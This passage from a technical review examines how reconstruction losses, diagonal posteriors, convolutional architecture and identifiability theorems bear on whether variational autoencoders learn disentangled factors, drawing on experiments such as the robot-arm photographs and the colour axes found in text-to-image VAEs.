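In *How Neural Losses Shape VAE Latents*, Strano, Cerovaz and colleagues (2026) ran a more tightly controlled study, but measured the encoder's noise instead of disentanglement. They trained VAEs on CelebA and on Tiny ImageNet, a varied collection of small photographs. They mixed squared pixel error with one of three other losses: a deep-feature distance called LPIPS, a loss based on features from the vision network DINOv2, or an adversarial loss, which comes from a second network that learns to tell real image patches from reconstructed ones. They balanced the gradients so that the added loss supplied 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the reconstruction signal.

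At every fixed β, a larger share of the new loss gave a smaller KL term, which means that the codes carried less information. Part of the reason is that a feature network cannot magnify the difference between two images by more than some factor $L$:

$$\|\Phi(x) - \Phi(\hat{x})\|^2 \le L^2\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$$

A reconstruction that is accurate in pixels is also accurate in features, up to a rescaling of the error, but the reverse need not hold. At the optimum, matching features therefore never takes more information than matching pixels to the corresponding accuracy. Comparing losses at the same β would confound the kind of loss with the amount of information in the code.

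Strano and colleagues separated the two in a second experiment by adjusting β during training until the KL term reached a chosen target. At the same KL, LPIPS and the adversarial loss both spread the noise more evenly across the latent coordinates than squared error did. Natural images vary mostly along a few directions in pixel space, and squared error rewards encoding those directions precisely, so a few coordinates become very precise while the rest stay close to the prior.

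This matters for the diagonal-posterior theory, which depends on coordinates having unequal effects on the image. Suppose two coordinates have perpendicular decoder columns and the best possible noise levels. If the noise variances are 0.01 and 0.25, rotating the code by 45 degrees multiplies the lowest possible noise-induced error by 2.6. If both variances are 0.05, the KL penalty for the noise is nearly the same, but the rotation does not change the error. A perceptual loss could therefore weaken the pressure towards particular axes, even if its distances match human judgments of similarity more closely.

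That is only a prediction, since Strano and colleagues didn't measure disentanglement. Their measure of evenness also includes coordinates that have switched off, so it could improve just because a model uses more of its coordinates. Repeating the experiment at matched KL on images with known factors would compare the losses much better than any existing experiment does.

### Photographs of a robot arm

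*On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (Gondal, Wuthrich and colleagues, 2019) provides real images with known factors. A robot arm held 3D-printed objects in front of three cameras inside a closed, evenly lit box. The seven factors are object colour (6 values), shape (6), size (2), camera height (3), background colour (3) and the positions of the arm's two joints (40 each). The researchers photographed all 1,036,800 combinations, then rendered each one in both a realistic and a simplified style.

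They trained the six methods from Locatello and colleagues' large study on each of the three datasets, with five settings per method and three random seeds per setting, for 270 models. All the models had Bernoulli decoders and therefore BCE losses, so the study compares images under a single reconstruction loss.

Gondal and colleagues found that every method had clearly better MIG scores when tested on the kind of images it was trained on. Models trained on either set of renderings transferred poorly to the photographs. The models failed most clearly in moving between datasets, although Michlo and colleagues cite the study as evidence that VAEs perform poorly on real-world data.

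Later results on the same images support that reading. *Weakly Supervised Disentangled Generative Causal Representation Learning* (2020) compares β-TCVAE with DEAR, a method that receives some supervision. The scores use Kim and Mnih's metric, on which higher is better.

| Trained on | Tested on | β-TCVAE | DEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic renderings | Realistic renderings | 0.580 | 0.954 |
| Photographs | Photographs | 0.579 | 0.958 |
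| Realistic renderings | Photographs | 0.361 | 0.488 |
| Photographs | Realistic renderings | 0.344 | 0.557 |

β-TCVAE did almost exactly as well on photographs as on renderings, so camera noise and real surfaces were not what held it back. DEAR's much higher scores show that the photographs contain enough information to separate the factors. But these are photographs of one tidy scene with a complete grid of factor values, which is a long way from ordinary pictures.

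The factors the models learned fit the idea that pixel error determines what a model encodes. According to Gondal and colleagues, some of the best models separated camera height, background colour, object size and the two arm movements, though imperfectly. They did poorly on some shapes, such as the pyramid and cone, and some colours, such as olive and brown. Camera height and background colour cause the largest pixel differences, while the difficult shapes and colours change few pixels. When models trained on realistic renderings reconstructed photographs, they usually got the background, arm and camera height right but often got the object wrong.

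Good settings transferred better than trained models did. Gondal and colleagues chose the method and settings that worked best on one set of renderings, then used them to train on photographs. This choice beat a random one 72 percent of the time when based on the realistic renderings and 78 percent when based on the simplified ones. Locatello and colleagues studied unrelated datasets and found a figure of about 53 percent when both the dataset and the metric changed. The two studies' procedures differ somewhat, but the gap suggests that which settings work depends more on a scene's factors and layout than on its realism.

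### Colour in the VAEs of text-to-image models

Text-to-image generators such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion use VAEs trained on many natural images. The encoder compresses a picture into a small grid with several numbers, called channels, at each position. A separate network generates new grids, and the decoder turns them into pictures. These VAEs are trained with perceptual and adversarial losses and very little regularisation, with a β of around one millionth.

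Pach, Bader and colleagues (2026), in *The Latent Color Subspace*, passed 400 images, each a single flat colour, through FLUX's encoder, averaged each code over its positions and applied PCA. Three components explained all the variance. The first ran from dark to light. The other two formed a plane in which hue was the angle and saturation was the distance from the centre. The VAEs of three other generators organised colour in a similar way.

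This is weaker evidence of disentanglement than it looks. A flat colour is just three numbers, and Pach and colleagues sampled their colours evenly by hue, saturation and value. PCA on the raw red, green and blue values of such a sample already gives a grey axis, with about 73 percent of the variance, and a plane of hues. The result shows that the encoder treats flat colours almost linearly. It does not show whether single channels carry single properties, because PCA would find the same structure if the channels were thoroughly mixed.

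Santamaria, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications*, worked with natural images, adding a constant to one latent channel at every position and decoding the result. In the VAEs of five generators, with 4 to 32 channels, small additions changed only the colours of the picture, but larger ones also distorted edges and textures. A single channel usually shifted a mixture of colours, and several channels could shift the picture towards the same colour. Colour therefore had its own set of directions in the code, but it was not disentangled in the strict sense of one factor per coordinate.

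Santamaria and colleagues found those directions by fitting a linear map to each encoder and extracting the image patterns that affected the code most. In all five VAEs, the leading patterns included a brightness axis and two opponent-colour axes, roughly red against green and blue against yellow. Earlier research had found the same three axes by decorrelating the colours of natural scenes. The linear maps are only approximate, explaining about 65 percent of the models' responses on average across all tests. When the researchers replaced only the encoder with its linear version, on patches of 16 by 16 pixels, the figure was 40 percent on average and essentially zero for Stable Diffusion 3.

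A method based on these directions increased how often FLUX produced the requested colour from 6 to 81 percent on one part of a benchmark for exact colours. But to find the directions for this method, the researchers had to measure how each channel changed the colours of seven reference objects. Someone who already knows which factor to look for can recover it even from a code that mixes it with others.

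### An autoencoder that aligns without noise

Santamaria and colleagues also trained smaller models from scratch on Tiny ImageNet, including VAEs and plain autoencoders with the same convolutional design and 3, 4, 8 or 16 channels. In both kinds of model, when there were three channels, they lined up closely with the colour axes. One channel controlled brightness and the other two controlled the opponent colours. Models with more channels generally mixed colour across them.

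Santamaria and colleagues point out that the diagonal-posterior theory predicts this alignment with the colour axes for the VAE but not for the plain autoencoder. Since the plain autoencoder also aligned with them, without noise, the VAE's alignment is not good evidence that noise was responsible.

The minimum of the reconstruction loss can't have determined the axes either, because the decoder can undo any invertible mixing of the three channels. The statistics of natural images make brightness and the opponent colours plausible candidates, but the decoder could still undo any such mixing of them. Something about the networks or their training must therefore have determined the axes. One possibility is the optimiser, Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so its updates depend on how the channels are rotated.

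Convolution probably helped the code align with colour by limiting how the network could mix values. In these models, a 64 by 64 image becomes a 16 by 16 grid with three channels, or 768 numbers. A fully connected layer could mix all 768 in any way, but a convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position, so it has to combine the channels in the same way everywhere. Colour suits this constraint because red is the same in every part of an image. The VAEs in the benchmark studies usually have fully connected layers next to the code, which may be why a plain autoencoder can align with colour here but not with the factors of dSprites.

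The colour result concerns only one factor, and Santamaria and colleagues showed the alignment in pictures without scoring it. They varied the type of autoencoder and the number of channels but did not isolate the effect of the reconstruction loss or the architecture.

### Convolution as a rival cause on the benchmarks

The large benchmark studies don't show how much convolution contributes, because they used the same kind of convolutional network throughout. Its square filters slide along rows and columns, which singles out the horizontal and vertical directions in a way that pixel-wise losses do not. This could explain why Higgins and colleagues' β-VAE encoded position on dSprites along horizontal and vertical axes, even though average pixel distances barely favour these over diagonals.

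One could test this by shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way. The shuffle would preserve every squared distance between images and every angle between directions in pixel space, so the explanations based on perceived distance and on the diagonal posterior both predict no change in disentanglement. It would put only the convolutional layers at a disadvantage, because neighbouring pixels would no longer be related. A large drop in disentanglement would mean that the architecture is responsible for much of it.

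However, convolution is not sufficient for disentanglement on the benchmarks. Simon and colleagues lowered disentanglement by replacing the diagonal posterior while keeping the rest of the architecture. Michlo and colleagues raised it on XYSquares by blurring the loss, without changing the networks.

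## How this fits with proofs that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible

Locatello and colleagues proved that no method can find disentangled representations from unlabelled data in general. This is consistent with VAEs sometimes disentangling dSprites and 3D Shapes, because the theorem concerns every possible way of turning factors into images, while a VAE can succeed on images that happen to suit it.

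### The theorem

Locatello and colleagues first stated the theorem in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018). Let $z$ be a list of two or more continuous factors that are independent, so that $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$. Then infinitely many invertible functions $f$ have both of these properties:

- $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$.
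- Every coordinate of $f(z)$ depends on every factor, meaning that $\partial f_i/\partial z_j \neq 0$ for all $i$ and $j$, almost everywhere.

The theorem assumes that the factors are independent, although Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent factors. It makes no assumptions about how the factors produce images.

If one decoder turns $z$ into images, a second decoder can take $\hat{z} = f(z)$, undo $f$ and then apply the first. Both produce the same images with the same probabilities, so it is impossible to tell from the images alone whether they came from $z$ or $\hat{z}$. A representation that gives each entry of $z$ its own coordinate mixes all the entries of $\hat{z}$, so the representation any method learns is entangled with respect to $z$, $\hat{z}$ or both.

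If the factors are standard Gaussians, $f$ can simply be a rotation, as in the earlier example of a code turned by 45 degrees. For any other distribution, the proof stretches each factor into a Gaussian, rotates, and then reverses the stretching:

$$f = F^{-1} \circ \Phi \circ A \circ \Phi^{-1} \circ F$$

Here $F$ replaces each factor with its cumulative probability, which is uniform between 0 and 1. Then $\Phi^{-1}$ turns each uniform value into a Gaussian one, and $A$ is a rotation or reflection matrix with no zero entries. The last two steps return the result to the original distribution.

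Suppose two uniform factors have the values 0.5 and 0.9, and $A$ takes the sum and difference of their Gaussian values, each divided by $\sqrt{2}$. The Gaussian values are 0 and 1.28, which $A$ turns into 0.91 and −0.91. Converting these back to uniform values gives (0.82, 0.18). Raising only the first factor, to 0.6, gives (0.86, 0.23). Both new coordinates change, even though they are as uniform and independent as the original factors.

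### The older result in nonlinear ICA

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a method for recovering independent sources from their mixtures, such as the voices of several speakers from several microphones. If the mixing is linear and at most one source is Gaussian, ICA can recover the sources up to order and scale. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that this guarantee does not hold when the mixing can be any smooth, invertible function.

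Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, describe one of the standard counterexamples, the Darmois construction. For an image with just two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, it defines

$$y_1 = P(X_1 \le x_1), \qquad y_2 = P(X_2 \le x_2 \mid X_1 = x_1)$$

The first coordinate, $y_1$, is uniform, and the second is uniform for every value of the first pixel, so the two are independent. But $y_1$ is only the brightness of the first pixel on a different scale, and starting from the second pixel gives another pair of independent coordinates. The construction works even when the true sources are dependent. So the independence of the coordinates is not evidence that they are the true factors.

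Locatello, in the thesis *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), explains that the newer theorem adds a proof that the alternative factors can be completely entangled with the original ones. The theorem also allows for noisy images and for images with more pixels than factors.

### What a VAE uses besides the distribution

The theorem applies to VAEs as much as to any other method. It rules out learning the factors from the distribution of images alone, but a VAE also relies on two other things.

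dSprites shows how little the distribution contains. All its images are equally likely, so one could assign them to the grid of factor values in any order without changing that distribution. In nearly all of these assignments, one step of "x position" would lead to an unrelated picture. They look absurd only to someone who has a way of judging which pictures are similar.

The reconstruction loss supplies such a judgement because it defines a distance between images. The rule for comparing pixel values is not part of the data, which is why ordinary and blurred MSE can order the same XYSquares images differently. The diagonal posterior adds a preference for latent axes whose effects are perpendicular under that distance. XYSquares with ordinary MSE comes close to the situation in the theorem, since all positions of a square are equally far apart and the loss gives the VAE almost no guidance.

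The earlier numerical example shows how perpendicularity can exclude the alternative factors. Let the two uniform factors be an object's horizontal and vertical position, and suppose that small moves in these two directions change the image equally and perpendicularly. With the code $f(z)$, the two coordinates move the object in directions that meet at an angle $\alpha$ with

$$\cos\alpha = \frac{\varphi_1^2 - \varphi_2^2}{\varphi_1^2 + \varphi_2^2}$$

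where $\varphi_j$ is the Gaussian density at the stretched value of factor $j$. At (0.5, 0.9), the angle is about 47 degrees. It is 90 degrees only where $\varphi_1 = \varphi_2$, which is on the two diagonals of the square of positions.

This may partly explain why Higgins and colleagues' β-VAE learned horizontal and vertical axes on dSprites, where average pixel distances barely favour them. Positions fill a square evenly, so a code that matches the Gaussian prior has to stretch them. Stretching along horizontal and vertical axes keeps the decoder's columns perpendicular everywhere. Rotating the stretched code by 45 degrees preserves its match to the prior but leaves most of the columns no longer perpendicular.

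### One set of colours, two sets of factors

These preferences help only if they select the factors that someone wants. For example, a dataset might consist of flat colours whose red, green and blue values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. One can also describe each colour by its value (the largest of the three channels), its saturation (one minus the ratio of the smallest channel to the largest) and its hue (its place on the colour wheel).

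Hue, saturation and value are also independent in this dataset. Given the largest channel, the other two are uniform between zero and that maximum, so their ratios to it do not depend on its size. The middle channel is equally likely to lie anywhere between the smallest and the largest, so the hue is uniform whatever the saturation. Sampling hue, saturation and value from the right distributions would therefore produce the same collection of images as sampling red, green and blue.

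A VAE trained on these images cannot match both designers' lists of factors. If it gave red, green and blue a coordinate each, it would score perfectly against the first list, but its MIG against the second would be 0, because hue, saturation and value each depend equally on all three channels.

Squared error would probably favour red, green and blue over hue and value, because red, green and blue change the image in perpendicular directions. For an orange with red at 1, green at 0.5 and blue at 0, raising the value adds red and half as much green, while shifting the hue towards yellow adds only green, so these two directions are about 63 degrees apart. A different reconstruction loss could favour hue and value, but the images contain no evidence about which description their designer had in mind.

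### Maps that preserve distances or angles

Several theorems show that the factors become identifiable under certain restrictions on the map from factors to images. *When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?* (Horan, Richardson and Weiss, 2021) assumes local isometry, $J^\top J = I$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of that map. Small changes of equal size in any factor, or combination of factors, then change the image by equal amounts. Two isometric descriptions of the same images can differ only by a rotation, a reflection or a shift. If the factors are independent and sufficiently non-Gaussian, linear ICA can undo the rotation.

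Their proof uses two classical algorithms instead of a VAE. The first, Hessian eigenmaps, applies PCA to small neighbourhoods of similar images and fits the pieces together into one map. The second is a form of linear ICA. With unlimited data, the combination recovers the factors up to their order and a separate rescaling of each. The isometry only has to hold after a suitable rescaling.

Horan and colleagues tested this on eight sets of realistic images made with the image generator StyleGAN2. Each set had 3,000 images that varied in two ways, such as a cat's pose and fur colour. Their method recovered the factors in all eight sets, while the autoencoders they tried, including a β-VAE, did no better than PCA. On one set of cats, the average correlation with the true factors was 0.97 for their method and 0.39 for one of the autoencoders. The comparison is weak evidence of what VAEs can do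 at their best, because Horan and colleagues used a single β from another paper and acknowledge that their baselines were not exhaustive.

*Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology* (2026) objects that local isometry is not a general property of images, citing position and scale. A white square that is twice as wide changes twice as many pixels when it moves one pixel sideways. Rescaling position and scale separately cannot remove this dependence, even if the dataset's creator sampled the two factors independently.

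Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022) relax the isometry assumption in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*. They prove identifiability for conformal maps, which preserve angles but can magnify some regions more than others. With three or more factors, the main requirement is that at most one is Gaussian. The proof for this case relies on Liouville's theorem, by which the only conformal maps between spaces of the same dimension are combinations of shifts, rotations, reflections, uniform scalings and inversions in a sphere. With two, their theorem requires each factor to lie in a bounded interval with a density that neither vanishes nor becomes infinite.

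### Perpendicular effects of any strength

A conformal map still requires every factor to have the same strength at a given image. An orthogonal map lets the strengths differ and requires only that different factors change the image in perpendicular directions. A diagonal posterior encourages this local orthogonality in a decoder.

Gresele and colleagues propose orthogonality as a general principle, which they call independent mechanism analysis. They argue that the factors behind data should influence it without any fine-tuning between them. For example, in a room full of speakers, each person's position determines how their voice reaches the microphones, and nobody chooses a position to fit the others'. Gresele and colleagues express this principle as a penalty that is zero only for perpendicular columns, and Reizinger and colleagues later derived the same penalty from the ELBO.

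The penalty excludes the Darmois construction in all but trivial cases. Since $y_1$ depends only on $x_1$, the Jacobian of the map from $y$ back to $x$ is triangular. A triangular matrix can have perpendicular columns only if it is diagonal, which here would require the pixels to be independent already.

Buchholz and colleagues show that other counterexamples remain after the known ones are excluded. If the data have a rotationally symmetric distribution, polar coordinates with suitable rescaling give independent factors with perpendicular effects, and rotating these coordinates gives infinitely many more solutions. They regard such cases as exceptional and conjecture that orthogonal maps are identifiable for typical data.

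They prove a weaker result. Suppose the factors fill a cube and the map from factors to data is known near the cube's boundary. Then no continuous deformation of the map inside the cube preserves both its orthogonality and the distribution of the data. Without the orthogonality requirement, such deformations are easy to construct. For example, one can rotate the points around a centre by an angle that shrinks to zero with distance, so that points near the boundary stay fixed. The theorem does not rule out isolated alternatives that no continuous deformation can reach.

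The link to VAEs is also limited. Reizinger and colleagues' derivation, which Allen disputes, requires an invertible decoder with as many latent coordinates as pixel values. No VAE in the benchmark studies has such a decoder. Even if the derivation is correct, a VAE that met its conditions would have found an orthogonal map, and we would still need to know that only one such map fits the data.

### Simon and colleagues' two propositions

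Simon and colleagues set out to prove this uniqueness. Both of their propositions assume perpendicular effects, and each adds a condition on the factors:

- Proposition 1 requires independent factors, of which at most one is Gaussian.
- Proposition 2 allows dependent factors but requires them to be bounded and every combination of their values to be possible. After a separate rescaling of each factor, the possible combinations must fill a cube.

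Under either condition, the images determine the factors up to order and a separate rescaling of each. Simon and colleagues illustrate the second condition with a ball on a field. In both Cartesian and polar coordinates, changing one coordinate moves the ball at right angles to the direction it moves when the other changes. On a rectangular field, every $x$ can occur with every $y$, but the greatest possible distance from the centre depends on the direction. Proposition 2 therefore favours the Cartesian description, even if the ball visits some places more often than others.

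The propositions also need two technical conditions. The first is that the map is real-analytic, meaning its derivatives at one point determine it nearby, and stays well behaved at the extremes of each factor. Polar coordinates, for example, are not well behaved at the centre of the field, where changing the angle has no effect. The second is that the model has "no purely joint variation", which is easiest to understand from the proof.

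We can write each Jacobian as $J = QD$, where $Q$ has perpendicular columns of length 1 and the diagonal matrix $D$ contains the strengths. For two models $f$ and $g$ of the same images, the matrix $R = Q_f^\top Q_g$ describes how their directions are rotated relative to each other. The two models have the same factors if $R$ only reorders axes and flips signs.

With two factors, the conversion from one model's factors to the other's maps a square onto itself and sends sides to sides. Along each side, the two models' directions therefore agree, up to order and sign, and $R$ is constant. So at a corner, all derivatives of $R$ along a single coordinate are zero. The condition on joint variation then implies that all mixed derivatives are zero there too. Because $R$ is analytic, it is constant over the whole square.

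Without that condition, the proof would cover only the boundary. If $R$ rotated the axes by $u_1u_2(1-u_1)(1-u_2)$ radians, $R$ would be constant on all four sides of the square but vary inside it. Buchholz and colleagues left open whether isolated alternatives exist, and Simon and colleagues exclude this kind of difference by assumption. They argue that if two factors jointly had an effect that belonged to neither alone, the mechanism behind it would belong to no factor. This argument makes the assumption attractive, but it is not evidence that real images satisfy it.

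### The flow experiments

Simon and colleagues tested both propositions by training 720 normalizing flows, half of them with Gresele and colleagues' penalty. To create dependent factors, they drew three quarters of the samples from a randomly initialised flow and the rest uniformly, so that every combination remained possible. They recovered dependent factors about as well as independent ones, which supports their claim that disentanglement does not require statistical independence.

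They also trained VAEs on the data with six independent factors. The correlation in the table is the average rank correlation between each true factor and its matching coordinate.

| Model | Correlation | MIG | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow without penalty | 0.71 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| VAE | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| Flow with penalty | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.89 |

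The VAEs fall between the two kinds of flow, as one would expect if a diagonal posterior encourages orthogonality only approximately. Simon and colleagues argue that a VAE encourages both properties in their theory, independence through its prior and orthogonal effects through its diagonal posterior.

The data were built to satisfy the theory's main assumptions, so the experiment shows that the theory can work in practice but not that it holds for photographs. Recovery was worse with nine factors than with fewer, and in some runs the latent space ended up folded onto itself. To discourage folding, Simon and colleagues added a loss that requires some knowledge of the range of the factors. Their orthogonality penalty needs the full Jacobian at every training step, which takes too much computation for images.

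In another experiment, they varied the shape of the region that the factors filled. For a crescent with a particular symmetry, the flows found two different solutions that fitted equally well, so the data can fit more than one description even when the factors have perpendicular effects.

### Does this challenge the impossibility theorem?

Simon and colleagues' first proposition is consistent with the impossibility theorem, because it adds assumptions about the map from factors to images that the theorem does not make. Under those assumptions, a decoder that starts from the scrambled factors $f(z)$ is no longer a valid alternative. Simon and colleagues nonetheless write that the proposition "directly challenges the widely accepted impossibility result". Locatello and colleagues had themselves said that suitable assumptions about models and data could make disentanglement possible. Horan and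 colleagues, whose result has the same form as Simon and colleagues', say that it does not contradict the theorem.

The proposition challenges a looser reading of the theorem, that disentanglement is hopeless without labels or other side information. The proposition's assumptions are general enough to cover many kinds of data, and none is specific to content such as cats, colours or positions.

Simon and colleagues treat orthogonality as part of the definition of a factor rather than a property to check in a dataset. This simplifies the theory, but it means that hue and value would not count as separate factors under squared error, although people routinely treat them as separate. The definition also depends on which reconstruction loss is used to measure the angles.

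Unsupervised disentanglement requires some assumption, but that assumption need not be orthogonality. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) treats orthogonality as one of a broader class of conditions on how factors act, and derives identifiability from properties of the generating map under a wide range of factor distributions.

### Allen's conditions

Allen also proves that factors are identifiable under conditions that a diagonal posterior encourages. The true map and the learned decoder must produce the same distribution of noiseless images, and both must meet Allen's definition of disentanglement. Under that definition, the columns are perpendicular and each column's length depends only on its own coordinate.

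Allen's condition on lengths is stronger than any that Simon and colleagues require. The moving square violates it because the effect of position depends on scale. But Allen needs no condition on joint variation and can handle several Gaussian factors if their effects differ in strength.

The proof identifies the factors from the curvature of the images' log-density, so this curvature must differ between the factors' directions. If an object's positions fill a square evenly and equal moves always change the image equally, the density is flat and has no curvature in either direction. Allen's theorem then doesn't apply to the horizontal and vertical axes, but Horan and colleagues' theorem covers this case.

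| Theorem | Effects of the factors on the image | Distribution of the factors | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horan and colleagues | Perpendicular and equally strong everywhere, after rescaling | Independent, non-Gaussian | Identifiable |
| Buchholz and colleagues, conformal | Perpendicular and equally strong at each image | Independent, at most one Gaussian | Identifiable |
| Buchholz and colleagues, orthogonal | Perpendicular | Independent | No continuous deformation away from the boundary |
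| Simon and colleagues, 1 | Perpendicular, no purely joint variation | Independent, at most one Gaussian | Identifiable |
| Simon and colleagues, 2 | Perpendicular, no purely joint variation | Bounded, all combinations possible | Identifiable |
| Allen | Perpendicular, each strength depends on one factor | Independent, unequal curvature of the image density | Identifiable |

### Are real factors perpendicular in pixel space?

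Wall hue and floor hue in 3D Shapes satisfy the condition almost exactly. They change different pixels, so the product of their effects is zero at every pixel. Position and scale can also be perpendicular, even though they violate local isometry. Growing a square around its centre adds pixels at both its left and right edges, while moving it sideways adds pixels at one edge and removes them at the other, so the two edges' contributions to the dot product cancel.

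The hue and brightness of a single surface fail the test, as the orange example shows. This matters for ordinary photographs, where both lighting and object colours vary. The problem doesn't arise in 3D Shapes, which varies hue but not brightness.

Even horizontal and vertical movement do not always change an image in perpendicular directions. For a soft-edged elliptical blob twice as long as it is wide, the two changes are perpendicular when the blob is upright. If its long axis runs from bottom left to top right, the changes from moving it right and moving it down are only about 53 degrees apart. dSprites contains ellipses at 40 orientations, so its position factors have perpendicular effects at only some images. A VAE can still learn axes that work well on average, but the theorems require perpendicular effects at every image.

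dSprites also falls outside the theorems in more basic ways. Its shape factor has only three values, and its rotation factor closes into a circle. *Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology* points out that no local measurement can distinguish a circle from an interval. Its own method, FactoMap, therefore requires the user to say which factors are periodic. Hard edges cause a further problem. When a white square moves, the squared error grows in proportion to the distance moved, not to its square, so with ever finer pixels the image would have no derivative with respect to position. The theorems apply only to smoother versions of the benchmark, with soft-edged objects and factors that vary continuously along a line.
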